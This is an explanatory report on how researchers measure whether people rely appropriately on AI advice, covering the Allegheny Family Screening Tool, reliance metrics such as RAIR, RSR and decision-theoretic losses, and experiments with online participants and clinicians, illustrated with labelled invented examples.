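# Measuring appropriate reliance on AI advice and telling justified disagreement from error

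## What it means to rely on a tool's advice

Appropriate reliance on AI advice means following an algorithm's recommendation when that is the better choice and rejecting it when it is not. The idea comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, where researchers first worried about autopilots and alarms. Researchers in human–computer interaction now study reliance on software that scores loan applicants, patients, defendants and families. An organisation that buys such software but leaves the decision to a person hopes the two together will decide better than either would alone, which can only happen if the person can tell good advice from bad.

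Checking whether a person relies appropriately on a tool's advice takes several steps. The person first looks at a case, such as a loan application, and forms a first judgement, which is what they would decide without help. The tool then gives its advice. Here, a "tool" is any algorithm or AI system that gives a score, a recommendation or an answer to someone who makes the final decision. The person then decides, and if the decision goes against the advice, it is called an override. Later, often much later, the records show whether the borrower repaid the loan or stopped paying. An evaluator compares the decision with that outcome and concludes that the person should have listened to the tool, or was right not to.

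Most of the problems arise in that last comparison, because the recorded outcome is used as the correct answer and it can be wrong for ordinary reasons. The first judgement matters too. If a loan officer would have refused the applicant anyway and the tool also advises refusal, the decision agrees with the advice without depending on it. Reliance means letting the advice settle the decision, so agreement alone cannot show it.

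### Judges and advisors

Psychologists had a clean way to measure reliance on advice well before the current wave of AI research. In a judge–advisor experiment, one person (the judge) has to answer a question and another (the advisor) offers an opinion on it. *Advice taking and decision-making* (Bonaccio and Dalal, 2006) reviewed the early experiments. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 papers published between 2006 and 2020 and describes the usual procedure. Participants answer a set of numerical questions, see the opinion of one or more anonymous peers whether they want it or not, and then give a revised answer. The distance between the two answers, for which there are several formulas, shows how far the advice moved them. The experimenter can also compare the final answer with the truth, or with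 a benchmark such as giving both opinions equal weight.

In AI research, an algorithm replaces the peer as advisor. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through people's behaviour. Twenty used a multi-step procedure, so that participants could make a first judgement before getting the advice. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22. Another review, *Advice from artificial intelligence* (2024), applies the judge–advisor framework to software, but only to software that advises and leaves the decision to a person. It excludes systems that act on their own and those that act unless a human overseer steps in. Real tools do not always fit just one of these categories.

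Laboratory experiments also leave out much of what makes advice hard to handle at work. Kämmer and colleagues describe a typical experiment in which people decide within minutes, have no organisational role, will never meet the advisor again and can lose at most a small payment. Professionals who take advice inside organisations may spend months on a decision and have time, status or reputation at stake. More than four in five of the 143 papers used laboratory experiments, and fewer than one in four used field data.

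Guerdan, Holstein and Wu (2022), in *Under-reliance or misalignment?*, point out that reliance studies have asked participants to predict the sale price of houses, the nutrients in food or the type of forest in an image. Nobody disputes what a house sold for. The experimenter therefore has an undisputed right answer as well as each participant's first judgement, but an employer who wants to run the same check on staff may well have neither.

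### Trust and reliance

Trust in a tool is different from reliance on it, though many organisations would find it easier to ask staff about trust. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour. Lee and See describe beliefs leading to attitudes, attitudes to intentions and intentions to actions, but any of these steps can fail. An operator may trust an automated system and intend to use it, yet not have the time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

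Raees and Papangelis note that a person may also have to rely on a system they have little trust in. Questionnaires handle the case where someone trusts a tool but overrides it especially badly. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied workers at a child welfare hotline who see a risk score for each family. A worker can think the score is a perfectly good estimate of one kind of risk and still decide on other grounds, such as what the caller has just said or a recent visit by an investigator. The county does not expect its workers to follow the score every time, and an override like this is not evidence of distrust. Finding out whether somebody uses a tool well requires looking at their decisions, because a favorable survey answer is not evidence of it.

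### Misuse, disuse and abuse

The standard terms for poor reliance on automation date from 1997, when Parasuraman and Riley classified the ways people deal with automation as use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use means that operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead people to make biased decisions or fail to monitor the machine. Disuse means neglecting automation that could have helped. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function, or install the result, without due regard for how it affects human performance, leaving operators with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do.

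Disuse is the least straightforward of these. Parasuraman and Riley trace it commonly to false alarms, which often happen because whoever set the threshold ignored how rare the real danger is. As an invented example, if a detector catches nearly every real fault and gives a false alarm on only 1% of sound readings, but only one reading in ten thousand is a real fault, it will produce about a hundred false alarms for every true one. An operator who ignores an alarm is then right about 99% of the time. Whether ignoring alarms is a sensible policy depends on how much harm a missed fault would do, but the operator has a reasonable basis for it, even though a missed fault will look like neglect.

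Writers soon moved to plainer words. *A Framework of Automation Use*, a 2001 report by Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues for the US Army Research Laboratory, already defines disuse as under-use and misuse as relying too much. AI researchers now mostly write "over-reliance" and "under-reliance", as this report does from here on. The meaning has also narrowed. For Raees and Papangelis, over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, so applying either term to a case requires knowing whether the advice was correct. Parasuraman and Riley's "misuse" was broader, since a pilot who stops watching the instruments is misusing the autopilot even on a flight where nothing goes wrong. The newer pair has no counterpart to "abuse". That seems a loss, because it was the only term for faults by the people who install a tool, and Parasuraman and Riley held that abuse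 can bring about misuse and disuse.

The narrower definitions cause few problems when the correct answer becomes known. Lee and See give the example of the *Royal Majesty*, a cruise ship whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. This was clearly over-reliance. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that much of the research on people following machines too readily concerns this kind of diagnosis, in cockpits and clinics, where a person could in principle have known the correct answer at the time. Research on people ignoring algorithms has mostly dealt with forecasts about human behaviour, such as who will do well on a business degree or which defendant will be arrested again. Any forecaster, human or machine, will get some of those wrong. It is also much less clear in such settings that the recorded event is what the person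 was trying to judge.

### What the tool predicts and what the person judges

Guerdan and colleagues define three symbols, illustrated here with a loan office. The tool predicts default, because that is what the bank's records contain. This recorded label is Y. On their account, the loan officer is judging whether the applicant is creditworthy, which no one can look up in a database. This is the target outcome, Y* (read "Y star"). The officer may also have private information, Z, that the tool lacks, from a conversation or a visit to the premises.

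Suppose the tool advises against a loan to a shopkeeper. The officer has visited the shop and seen a signed order for the next two years (Z), so she approves the loan. Eight months later, a flood destroys the stock and the shopkeeper defaults. Y records the default, so the tool's advice looks correct and the officer's override counts as under-reliance. But the shopkeeper may have been as careful with money as the officer thought, in which case she was right about Y*.

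Bad luck, such as a flood, tends to average out over enough loans. But if a whole class of borrowers default for reasons that have little to do with how they handle money, the difference between Y and Y* becomes systematic. Guerdan and colleagues call this outcome measurement error. They argued in 2022 that evaluations of reliance largely ignored it and treated Y as though it were Y*.

The officer's manager could reply that a bank lends money to get it back, so the officer should be predicting default, even when a flood causes it. If the manager is right, Y and Y* are the same here and the officer made a mistake, though perhaps a forgivable one. The loan data can't settle this disagreement, so someone has to decide what the officer's job is before anyone can score how well she does it.

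Z raises a separate problem. If the officer merely has better information about who will default, Y is still a fair key, and over a few hundred loans her overrides should turn out better than the tool's advice would have, provided the records are otherwise sound, which is a big assumption. If she is judging something other than default, default outcomes can't show that she was right, however many loans are counted. People can also claim Z without having it. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. When their decisions diverged from the score, the caseworkers attributed the difference to the algorithm's heavy weighting of historical data and its lack of contextual knowledge. Wildeman writes that they "rationalized" the divergence, which is a useful caution, because the caseworkers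 may well have known something relevant, but someone who didn't could give the same explanation.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Child welfare has also produced the most closely studied tool of this kind. Since August 2016, Allegheny County, which surrounds Pittsburgh in Pennsylvania, has given its child welfare hotline staff, but not its investigators, a risk score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST). When someone reports a worry about a child, the call screener must decide whether to send an investigator or close the report. The model behind the score uses hundreds of items from county records. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), it estimates the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years of the report, and the screener sees the result as a number from 1 to 20. If the score is 18 or above and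 there is a child under 16 in the household, a "high-risk protocol" alert replaces the number and the software sets the decision to "investigate" by default. If the score is 12 or below and every child is at least seven, the default is to close the report. The AFST therefore does more than advise at both ends of the scale, although supervisors can override either default and regularly do.

The county has changed the model over time. De-Arteaga and colleagues explain that in the first version, one model predicted placement outside the home, a second predicted another call to the hotline about the same child, and the screener saw the highest score from either model for any child in the report. The county later dropped the second model, reasoning that a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. Version 2 followed in December 2018, according to the Allegheny County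 Department of Human Services (2019), and the department's 2024 paper labels scores from July 2019 onwards as Version 3. The department's undated web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the tool as in use but gives no version number, and it describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years".

Harm and removal are different events, because a child can suffer harm that never reaches a court, and a judge can order a removal over something that happened after the call. In the loan office notation, removal is Y, harm is much closer to Y*, and what the screener has just heard on the call is Z.

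Suppose the tool raises a high-risk alert, but the screener thinks the child is safe and her supervisor agrees to close the report. Fourteen months later, a judge removes the child. Under the usual scoring, the screener and her supervisor relied too little on the tool. That may be right, but the child may also have been safe on the day of the call, and the family's situation may have worsened the following year. If no removal had followed, the same scoring would have counted their decision as a good override, even though nobody would know whether the child had been safe. The outcome alone therefore doesn't show whether the person or the tool was wrong.

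## Measures of following advice and of following it at the right times

An evaluator can measure how much people follow a tool's advice without knowing who was right, which avoids the problems with using outcomes. But the result is neither good nor bad in itself, because the tool's advice may be poor. To find out whether people follow the advice at the right times, the evaluator needs to know the correct answers.

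### How often people follow

The simplest measure is the agreement fraction:

> agreement fraction = final decisions that match the advice ÷ all final decisions

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the final decision matches the advice. Calculating it doesn't require the person's judgement from before they saw the advice, so an organisation can use its ordinary records of advice and decisions. But the rate also includes cases where the person would have made the same decision without the advice, as when a loan officer would have refused the application anyway.

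In *Under what influence* (2026), Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues had twelve radiologists in Italy judge whether each of 120 knee MRI scans contained a lesion. The radiologists gave a first diagnosis, saw that of a simulated tool that was right 80% of the time, and then gave a final one. Their final diagnosis matched the tool's in 71% of cases. This figure overstates their reliance on the tool, because they switched to its answer in only 3% of cases. They changed their minds in 6%, so about half of the changes went away from the tool. Much of the agreement would be expected without any influence. The radiologists were right 79% of the time before they saw the advice, and a person with that accuracy and a tool with 80% accuracy will agree on about 67% of yes-or-no questions if their errors are unrelated (both right in 63%, both wrong in 4%).

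The switch fraction deals with this by leaving out every case where the person agreed with the tool from the start:

> switch fraction = disagreements where the person adopts the advice ÷ all initial disagreements

When the answer is a number, people can also move part of the way. The weight of advice, which Campagner and colleagues trace to work by Harvey and Fischer in 1997, records how far they go:

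> weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a valuer first puts a house at £300,000, the software suggests £400,000, and she settles on £340,000. She has moved £40,000 of the £100,000 gap, so the weight of advice is 0.4. A valuer who ignores the software scores 0, one who adopts its figure scores 1, and one who moves in the opposite direction gets a negative score. Some papers use absolute values in the formula, which loses the direction, so a valuer who drops from £300,000 to £260,000 would also score 0.4. If the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero and the case is excluded.

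On a yes-or-no question, the weight of advice is either 0, for someone who keeps their view, or 1, for someone who switches, so its average over the disagreements equals the switch fraction. Neither measure separates good switches from bad ones. For example, someone who switches in every disagreement has a switch fraction of 1 however accurate the tool is.

### Asking first or showing the advice at once

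Calculating either the switch fraction or the weight of advice requires knowing what the person thought before the advice arrived. Researchers usually ask them, as in a judge–advisor experiment. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from one or several AI systems, participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 7 each time they were asked for a judgment. To show that they had read the AI's explanation, they had to identify the features it highlighted.

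*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) treats access to the person's own prediction as a basic assumption. With that prediction, an experimenter can compare the final decisions with what the person alone, the AI alone, and the best combination of the two could have achieved.

The alternative is to show the case and the advice together. Four of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did this, often as one part of a larger set of experiments. The experimenter then can't observe anyone switching answers, but can still measure the average effect of the advice by giving a randomly chosen group no advice and comparing how often each group agrees with the tool. This comparison doesn't identify which decisions the advice changed, which an employer would need to know to assess one member of staff.

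Asking people for their own answer before showing them advice gives better data, but it also changes the task. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues acknowledge in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), whose measures appear below, that someone who has already worked through a case is mentally prepared when the advice arrives, and may be attached to the answer they have just given. They cite earlier research by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos suggesting that a first attempt without help can reduce over-reliance, and they think the same effect may have made their own participants slow to accept good advice. They add that a two-step procedure may be impossible or unwelcome at work. As a substitute, they suggest building a statistical model of decisions people made without advice and using it to estimate what a person would have said, though this too only approximates the first judgement.

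Repeated use of the same tool creates a further problem. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, with help from a tool trained on either balanced data or data with too many dengue cases. After registering their study plan, the researchers noticed that repeated contact with the tool could influence participants' answers before they saw the next piece of advice, so they added the trial number to their analysis to detect this effect. If a nurse has spent a month using a tool that suggests dengue too often, her "unaided" first judgement may already lean towards dengue, in which case the switch fraction will understate the tool's influence on her.

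Asking people for a second judgement also gives them a second look at the case. In the endoscopy experiments that Campagner and colleagues describe, clinicians watched a short video, recorded a diagnosis, and then watched the video again with the tool's markings on it. Some may have noticed something on the second viewing that had nothing to do with the markings. Half of the radiologists' changes on the knee scans moved away from the tool's advice, so people evidently change their minds for other reasons. A control group that looked twice without advice would show how much of the change was due to the tool.

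### Adding the answer key

The rest of the measures require someone to say which answer was right. Consider an invented example in which a person and a tool each answer yes or no in 1,000 cases. They give the same answer in 800 and disagree in 200. By the recorded label, the disagreements turn out like this:

| Who was right | Disagreements | Person switched to the tool | Person kept their own view |
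|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The tool | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| The person | 80 | 24 | 56 |
| Total | 200 | 84 | 116 |

The switch fraction is 84 ÷ 200, or 0.42. The person ends up right in 116 of the 200 cases, or 58%, by switching to good advice in 60 and rejecting bad advice in 56.

Schemmer and colleagues split that 58% into two measures, having set out the idea a year earlier in *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (2022). Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the disagreements where the tool was right, and relative self-reliance (RSR) covers those where the person was right:

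> RAIR = right switches to the tool ÷ disagreements where the tool was right = 60 ÷ 120 = 0.50
>
> RSR = own views rightly kept ÷ disagreements where the person was right = 56 ÷ 80 = 0.70

Both numbers are needed to assess a person's judgement. Someone who always switches to the tool's advice has a perfect RAIR of 1 but an RSR of 0, and someone who never switches has the reverse. For a person who switches at random, the two add up to 1 on average. The person in the example has a total of 1.20. They switched in 50% of the disagreements where the tool was right and in 30% of those where it was wrong, and this gap of 20 percentage points roughly indicates how well they can tell good advice from bad.

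Oddly, this person would have done better by not bothering. Always following the tool would have given 120 right answers on the disagreements, and they got 116. Schemmer and colleagues give a general test for this. Involving a person improves on the tool alone only if the mistakes they catch outnumber the good advice they throw away:

> RSR × disagreements where the person was right > (1 − RAIR) × disagreements where the tool was right

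Here that means 56 > 60, which is false. The advice did help the person, who would have had only 80 right answers without it. But Schemmer and colleagues define reliance as either appropriate or not, and it is appropriate only if the person and the tool together do better than either does alone. This person's reliance is not appropriate, because it misses that standard by a few cases in a thousand.

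The definition seems too strict to apply to an individual. Whether someone passes depends on the quality of the tool as well as their own judgement, so an equally skilled person could pass with one tool and fail with another. Schemmer and colleagues allow that other tasks could call for other standards, and they don't expect anyone to reach a RAIR and RSR of 1. Some of a tool's errors follow a pattern that a person can learn, but others are random and occur without warning. If all of them were random, the best policy would be to always follow either the tool or the person's own judgement, whichever was right more often. Scoring each case by its outcome also penalises a sensible decision that happens to turn out wrong, and every figure in the table would change if the recorded label were an unreliable indicator of the right answer.

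### Three ways to score the same decisions

The person's first judgement, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) treats these combinations as measurable in any workflow that logs the decisions and has a ground truth from validation or expert consensus. Raees and Papangelis found three views of which combinations count as good or bad reliance. The table below shows how each view labels them. Filling in the last column requires assuming that the person and the tool were both right in 720 of the 800 cases where they agreed and both wrong in the other 80, and that the person never abandoned a shared answer.

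| First judgement | Advice | Final decision | Traditional view | RAIR and RSR | Dominance view | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Left out | Detrimental reliance | 80 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Left out | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 60 |
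| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 24 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 56 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Left out | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Left out | Beneficial reliance | 720 |

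The traditional view ignores the person's first judgement. It measures over-reliance as the share of wrong advice that the person's final answer matches, and under-reliance as the share of right advice that the person rejects. In the example, the tool gave wrong advice 160 times and the person's final answer matched it 104 times, so the over-reliance rate is 65%. The tool gave right advice 840 times and the person rejected it 60 times, so the under-reliance rate is 7%. A manager who saw those figures would probably warn staff against trusting the tool too much.

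Schemmer and colleagues' approach gives the opposite impression, that the person's bigger problem is ignoring good advice. They leave out the cases where the person and the tool agreed at the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the tool or on themselves. Over-reliance becomes 24 out of 80, or 30%, and under-reliance becomes 60 out of 120, or 50%. Raees and Papangelis print another version in their appendix, which divides each kind of error by all the initial disagreements and would give 12% and 30%. A published over-reliance rate therefore means little unless its denominator is also reported.

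Leaving out cases where the person's initial decision already matched the advice seems right for judging how the tool affected decisions. In 80 of the 104 cases of "over-reliance" under the traditional view, the person had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. These 80 cases are poor evidence that people deferred to the tool, but an employer still has reason to care about them, since the tool may have reassured someone who would otherwise have checked again.

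The dominance view, which Federico Cabitza and others proposed in 2023, keeps all eight combinations and sorts them by whether the final decision was right. In this view, "over-reliance" means switching to the tool's answer, whereas everywhere else in the field it means an error. A switch from a wrong answer to a right one is therefore called "beneficial over-reliance".

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) notes another difference, which is that the dominance framework uses odds ratios where Schemmer and colleagues use proportions. Campagner and colleagues calculate two of these. Their measure of automation bias, the tendency to give in to wrong advice, compares the odds of a misleading switch with the odds of rightly holding firm, and takes both across all the cases:

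> automation bias = (24 ÷ 976) ÷ (56 ÷ 944) = 0.41

Their measure of self-anchoring bias, the tendency to stick with a wrong first answer, is likewise a ratio. It divides the number of times people wrongly kept their answer by the number of times they rightly switched. In the example there are 60 of each, so it equals 1. A value well above 1 is evidence of bias. The radiologists who read the knee scans had an automation bias of 0.02 and a self-anchoring bias of 6.94, so the tool almost never misled them, but they also ignored most of its good advice.

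Campagner and colleagues prefer these ratios partly because they use the whole sample, which can make the estimates more precise. But it is hard to see what the agreed cases contribute. If the person in the example had faced only the 200 disagreements and behaved identically, automation bias would be 0.35 instead of 0.41. The other 800 cases, in which nobody had to choose between two answers, change the measure even though the person handles disagreements the same way.

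Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and concluded that the field has no agreed metric and should adopt a standard one. Ten of the studies used the traditional view, ten used RAIR and RSR or something close to them, and two used the dominance view. Thirteen reported an over-reliance rate, but only eight reported an under-reliance rate. Sixteen reported plain accuracy, which doesn't distinguish someone who uses advice well from someone who never needed it. As the example shows, the choice of metric can determine whether a study reports too much reliance or too little.

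### An experiment with explanations

Many designers hope that explaining a tool's advice will help people judge when to follow it. Schemmer and colleagues tested this with 200 people recruited online and analysed the results of 199. Each participant judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then after seeing the tool's verdict, and earned a small bonus for each correct decision. For 99 participants, the tool also highlighted the words that had most affected its verdict. The tool was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it would be right on only half of them, and they didn't tell the participants how accurate it was.

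With highlighting, RAIR rose from 29.6% to 38.9%, a difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05). RSR fell slightly, from 71.9% to 69.5%. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that explanations can reduce under-reliance, and that this did not come simply from people following the tool more often, because that would also have lowered RSR significantly.

They also take the high RSR in the group without highlighting as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But those participants switched in 29.6% of the disagreements where the tool was right and 28.1% of those where it was wrong, which suggests that their high RSR came from a general tendency to keep their own answers. In the group with highlighting, the figures were 38.9% and 30.5%, so the explanations may have helped people slightly in telling good advice from bad.

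Final accuracy was low in both groups. Without highlighting, it fell from 55.5% to 53.9% after the advice, and with highlighting, it rose from 53.9% to 56.3%. The difference between those two changes was significant, but the groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly. Schemmer and colleagues report that neither group reached appropriate reliance as they define it. This was probably due in large part to the task. People are only slightly better than chance at spotting fake reviews, so they have little basis for judging whether advice about a review is wrong.

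Other attempts to improve reliance have had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis counted seven studies in which the intervention helped, five in which it did harm and six with no clear effect. Making people think before they accept advice tended to help, as did offering a second opinion. Explanations that highlight features, like the ones in the hotel experiment, mostly had no effect. The studies also use different tasks and measures, so it is hard to say how much of the disagreement between them is real.

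### A study of clinicians

Tasks with hotel reviews and online volunteers are very different from professional work. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini pooled results from more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings for *Calibrating Reliance*, a paper at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI-26). The settings include the knee scans and the endoscopy videos, which cover three of the six, along with spinal X-rays and heart traces (ECGs).

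Clinicians adopted the tool's answer in 28% of disagreements, with 44% for the X-rays and 13% for the knee scans. Cabitza and colleagues conclude that disuse was a more common and more serious barrier than misuse, although the usual worry is that people defer to machines. Their text and their table give slightly different values for both biases, but either set supports this conclusion. The values imply that clinicians switched in about a third of the disagreements where the tool was right and about a sixth of those where it was wrong. They were cautious, but clearly better than the hotel participants at telling good advice from bad.

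Some of the caution may come from the procedure, because participants in all six settings gave a diagnosis before seeing the advice. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this step makes people cling to their answers. The results are therefore weak evidence about hospitals where the software marks the image before the doctor looks at it, and over-reliance could be a much bigger problem there.

The clinicians' accuracy improved after the advice, by 2 percentage points according to the abstract and 3.5 according to the results. It improved even in two settings where the tool was less accurate than the average clinician. Cabitza and colleagues take this as a sign that a tool can support people in ways that don't depend on its own accuracy. But looking at a case a second time could produce the same pattern, and no clinician in these experiments did that without advice.

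Cabitza and colleagues' main result is a pooled score of 0.28 for appropriate reliance, which they class as "poor". Their formula is unusual, so the score doesn't necessarily mean that clinicians used the advice badly nearly three-quarters of the time. It is the share of all cases that count as appropriate reliance. A case counts if the clinician switched to correct advice, kept a right answer against wrong advice, or moved to the right answer after initially sharing the advice's wrong one. If both the clinician and the advice were right from the start, the case counts only if the clinician became more confident after seeing the advice. If both were wrong and the clinician kept the answer, it counts only if the clinician became less confident.

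The advice contradicted the clinician's first diagnosis in only 27% of cases. A clinician who handled all of those cases perfectly, and whose confidence never changed in the others, would score 0.27. So would a specialist who was already, and rightly, completely confident whenever the tool agreed, because a rating at the top of the scale can't go up. If agreement never affected their confidence, the person in the invented example would score 0.12, in the lowest band, "insufficient". If their confidence rose whenever they and the tool were both right, they would score 0.84, or "excellent", with exactly the same decisions.

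The score also varies between papers that use the same formula. For the ECG experiment, in which 21 medical professionals from Siena read 20 heart traces, Cabitza and colleagues report an appropriate reliance score of 0.17, while Campagner and colleagues report 0.52. Missing confidence ratings are a likely cause. The AAAI-26 paper has confidence results for only five of its six settings, and Campagner and colleagues describe no confidence ratings for the ECG experiment. If there were none, each team would have needed its own way to count the cases where the clinician and the tool agreed, which made up most of the data.

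## Scoring reliance by what could have been known at the time

RAIR, RSR and the older rates all penalise sensible decisions that turn out badly. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, give the example of two loan applications with identical details. The tool advises that both borrowers are unlikely to default, but one repays the loan and the other defaults. Under the usual definition, a lender who followed the advice both times relied on the tool appropriately for the loan that was repaid and over-relied on it for the other, although she could not have told them apart.

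Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, in which people rely appropriately if they accept advice when they should expect the tool to outperform them, and reject it otherwise. In their most extreme example, a person is right 60% of the time and the tool is right 99.999% of the time. It is sensible for the person to follow the tool when unsure, even on the rare occasion when the tool is wrong.

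The new definition raises the question of what information the expectation should use. If people go only by past accuracy, they will always follow whichever has the better record, themselves or the AI, and so can never do better than both. Details of the case can help them choose between the two. Fok and Weld mention photographers who rely on a camera's automatic exposure but override it in snow, where they know it tends to go wrong.

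Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman turned this idea into a measure researchers can calculate in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They also argue that the usual definition can lead to contradictory diagnoses of the same team. The invented person who disagreed with the tool in 200 of 1,000 cases would have done better by always following it, which looks like under-reliance. But 104 of that person's 164 wrong final answers matched wrong advice, which looks like over-reliance. Guo and colleagues say researchers have run into the same contradiction in real experiments.

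They argue that the usual definition fails to separate two problems. People may misjudge how often the tool is right in general, or they may fail to work out whether to follow it in a particular case. Telling them the tool's accuracy could fix the first problem, while the second may need a better display or a stronger incentive to think.

### Expected payoffs

In decision theory, a good choice is the one with the best expected payoff given the information available. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an umbrella. A person loses 100 points for getting caught in the rain without one and 50 points for carrying one on a dry day. If the chance of rain is 40%, the expected loss is 40 points for leaving the umbrella at home and 30 points for taking it. Taking it is the right decision, even though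 it probably won't be needed.

To apply this to reliance, Guo and colleagues imagine a rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's first judgement and the tool's advice, and who knows how often the person and the tool are each right in similar cases. This decision-maker picks the answer with the higher expected payoff. The real person's score can then be compared with the rational decision-maker's.

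Suppose that the 1,000 cases are loan applications, and that the 200 disagreements consist of 100 about returning customers and 100 about new ones, which the person can easily tell apart. The tool has long records for returning customers and is right in 80 of those disagreements. It knows less about new customers and is right in only 40. If every right answer is worth the same, the framework gives these values:

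| Quantity | Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Reliance level | γ | Probability of taking the tool's side, given an initial disagreement | 0.42 |
| Rational baseline | R₀ | Score from always following the tool or always following the person, whichever is better | 60% |
| Rational benchmark | R | Best expected score from choosing between them case by case | 70% |
| Value of rational complementation | Δ = R − R₀ | What choosing case by case can add | 10 points |
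| Mis-reliant benchmark | Rᵐ | Best expected score with the reliance level held at γ | 65.2% |
| Behavioural performance | B | The person's actual score | 58% |
| Reliance loss | (R − Rᵐ) ÷ Δ | Share of Δ lost by following the tool too often or too rarely | 0.48 |
| Discrimination loss | (Rᵐ − B) ÷ Δ | Share of Δ lost by following it in the wrong cases | 0.72 |

The reliance level is the switch fraction. The rational decision-maker follows the tool on returning customers and the person on new ones, and gets 80 + 60 = 140 of the 200 right. The ideal reliance level is therefore 0.50. Guo and colleagues call a level below the ideal under-reliance and a level above it over-reliance, so this person under-relies.

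The person switched 84 times. With only 84 switches to use, the best plan is to spend them all on returning customers, where the tool has the bigger advantage, and to keep the person's answer in the other 116 disagreements:

> Rᵐ = (84 × 0.8 + 16 × 0.2 + 100 × 0.6) ÷ 200 = 65.2%

The two losses add up to (R − B) ÷ Δ, which here is 12 ÷ 10, or 1.20. R − B is the distance from the benchmark down to the person's score, and Δ is the distance from the benchmark down to the baseline. The total exceeds 1 because the person finished 2 points below the baseline, losing those 2 points as well as the 10 that choosing case by case could have added. A total below 1 would mean that the person and the tool together had beaten both the person alone and the tool alone.

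Most of the loss came from following the tool in the wrong cases. If the person's choices within each group were unrelated to who turned out to be right, the original counts imply they followed the tool in 66 disagreements about returning customers and 18 about new ones. They had noticed the difference between the groups but didn't act on it consistently.

The rational decision-maker also provides a fairer standard for RAIR and RSR. Even the best policy produces 60 wrong answers, so its RAIR is 0.67 and its RSR is 0.75. The person's RSR of 0.70 was close to that standard, but their RAIR of 0.50 was well below it.

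### A good reliance level can hide bad decisions

Someone who settled every disagreement by tossing a coin would have a reliance level of about 0.50, the ideal in this example. By Guo and colleagues' definitions, they would neither over-rely nor under-rely, and their reliance loss would be zero. But they would get only half of the disagreements right, with a discrimination loss of 2.0. The term "appropriate reliance level" could therefore mislead readers if the discrimination loss isn't reported with it.

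*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) makes a similar point about how often people follow advice overall. If a tool is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, their accuracy could range from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which advice they reject.

Changing a tool's design can also affect how often people follow its advice without making them any better at judging when to follow it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared several ways of presenting advice. The designs differed in how often people followed the tool, but richer interfaces didn't help them tell right advice from wrong. People overrode the tool in 30.5% of trials, and more than two-thirds of those overrides were of correct advice. Because the tool was right in 75% of trials, people overriding it at random would have rejected three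 pieces of correct advice for every wrong one. The participants rejected about two, so they had some ability to tell right advice from wrong, but they would have done better to follow the tool every time.

Two designs can also earn equal scores while leading people to make different errors. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, compared a tool that recommends an answer with a "hypothesis-driven" design, which helps people weigh up the possible answers. The 290 participants performed equally well with both, but they needed less evidence before reaching a judgement when given recommendations, and this changed which kinds of error they made. Experts were as susceptible as novices. The two designs earn the same payoff if all errors are penalised equally, but a lender who loses far more from a default than from turning away a good customer would care which errors people make.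 Guo and colleagues' framework can account for this if the evaluator sets the payoffs to reflect those losses.

### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied their measures to data from three well-known experiments. In the first, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Lai and Tan asked people to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Some participants saw only an explanation, such as highlighted words. Others saw the tool's verdict, sometimes with an explanation or a statement of the tool's accuracy. Lai and Tan found that people did better and accepted the advice more often when they got more help from the tool.

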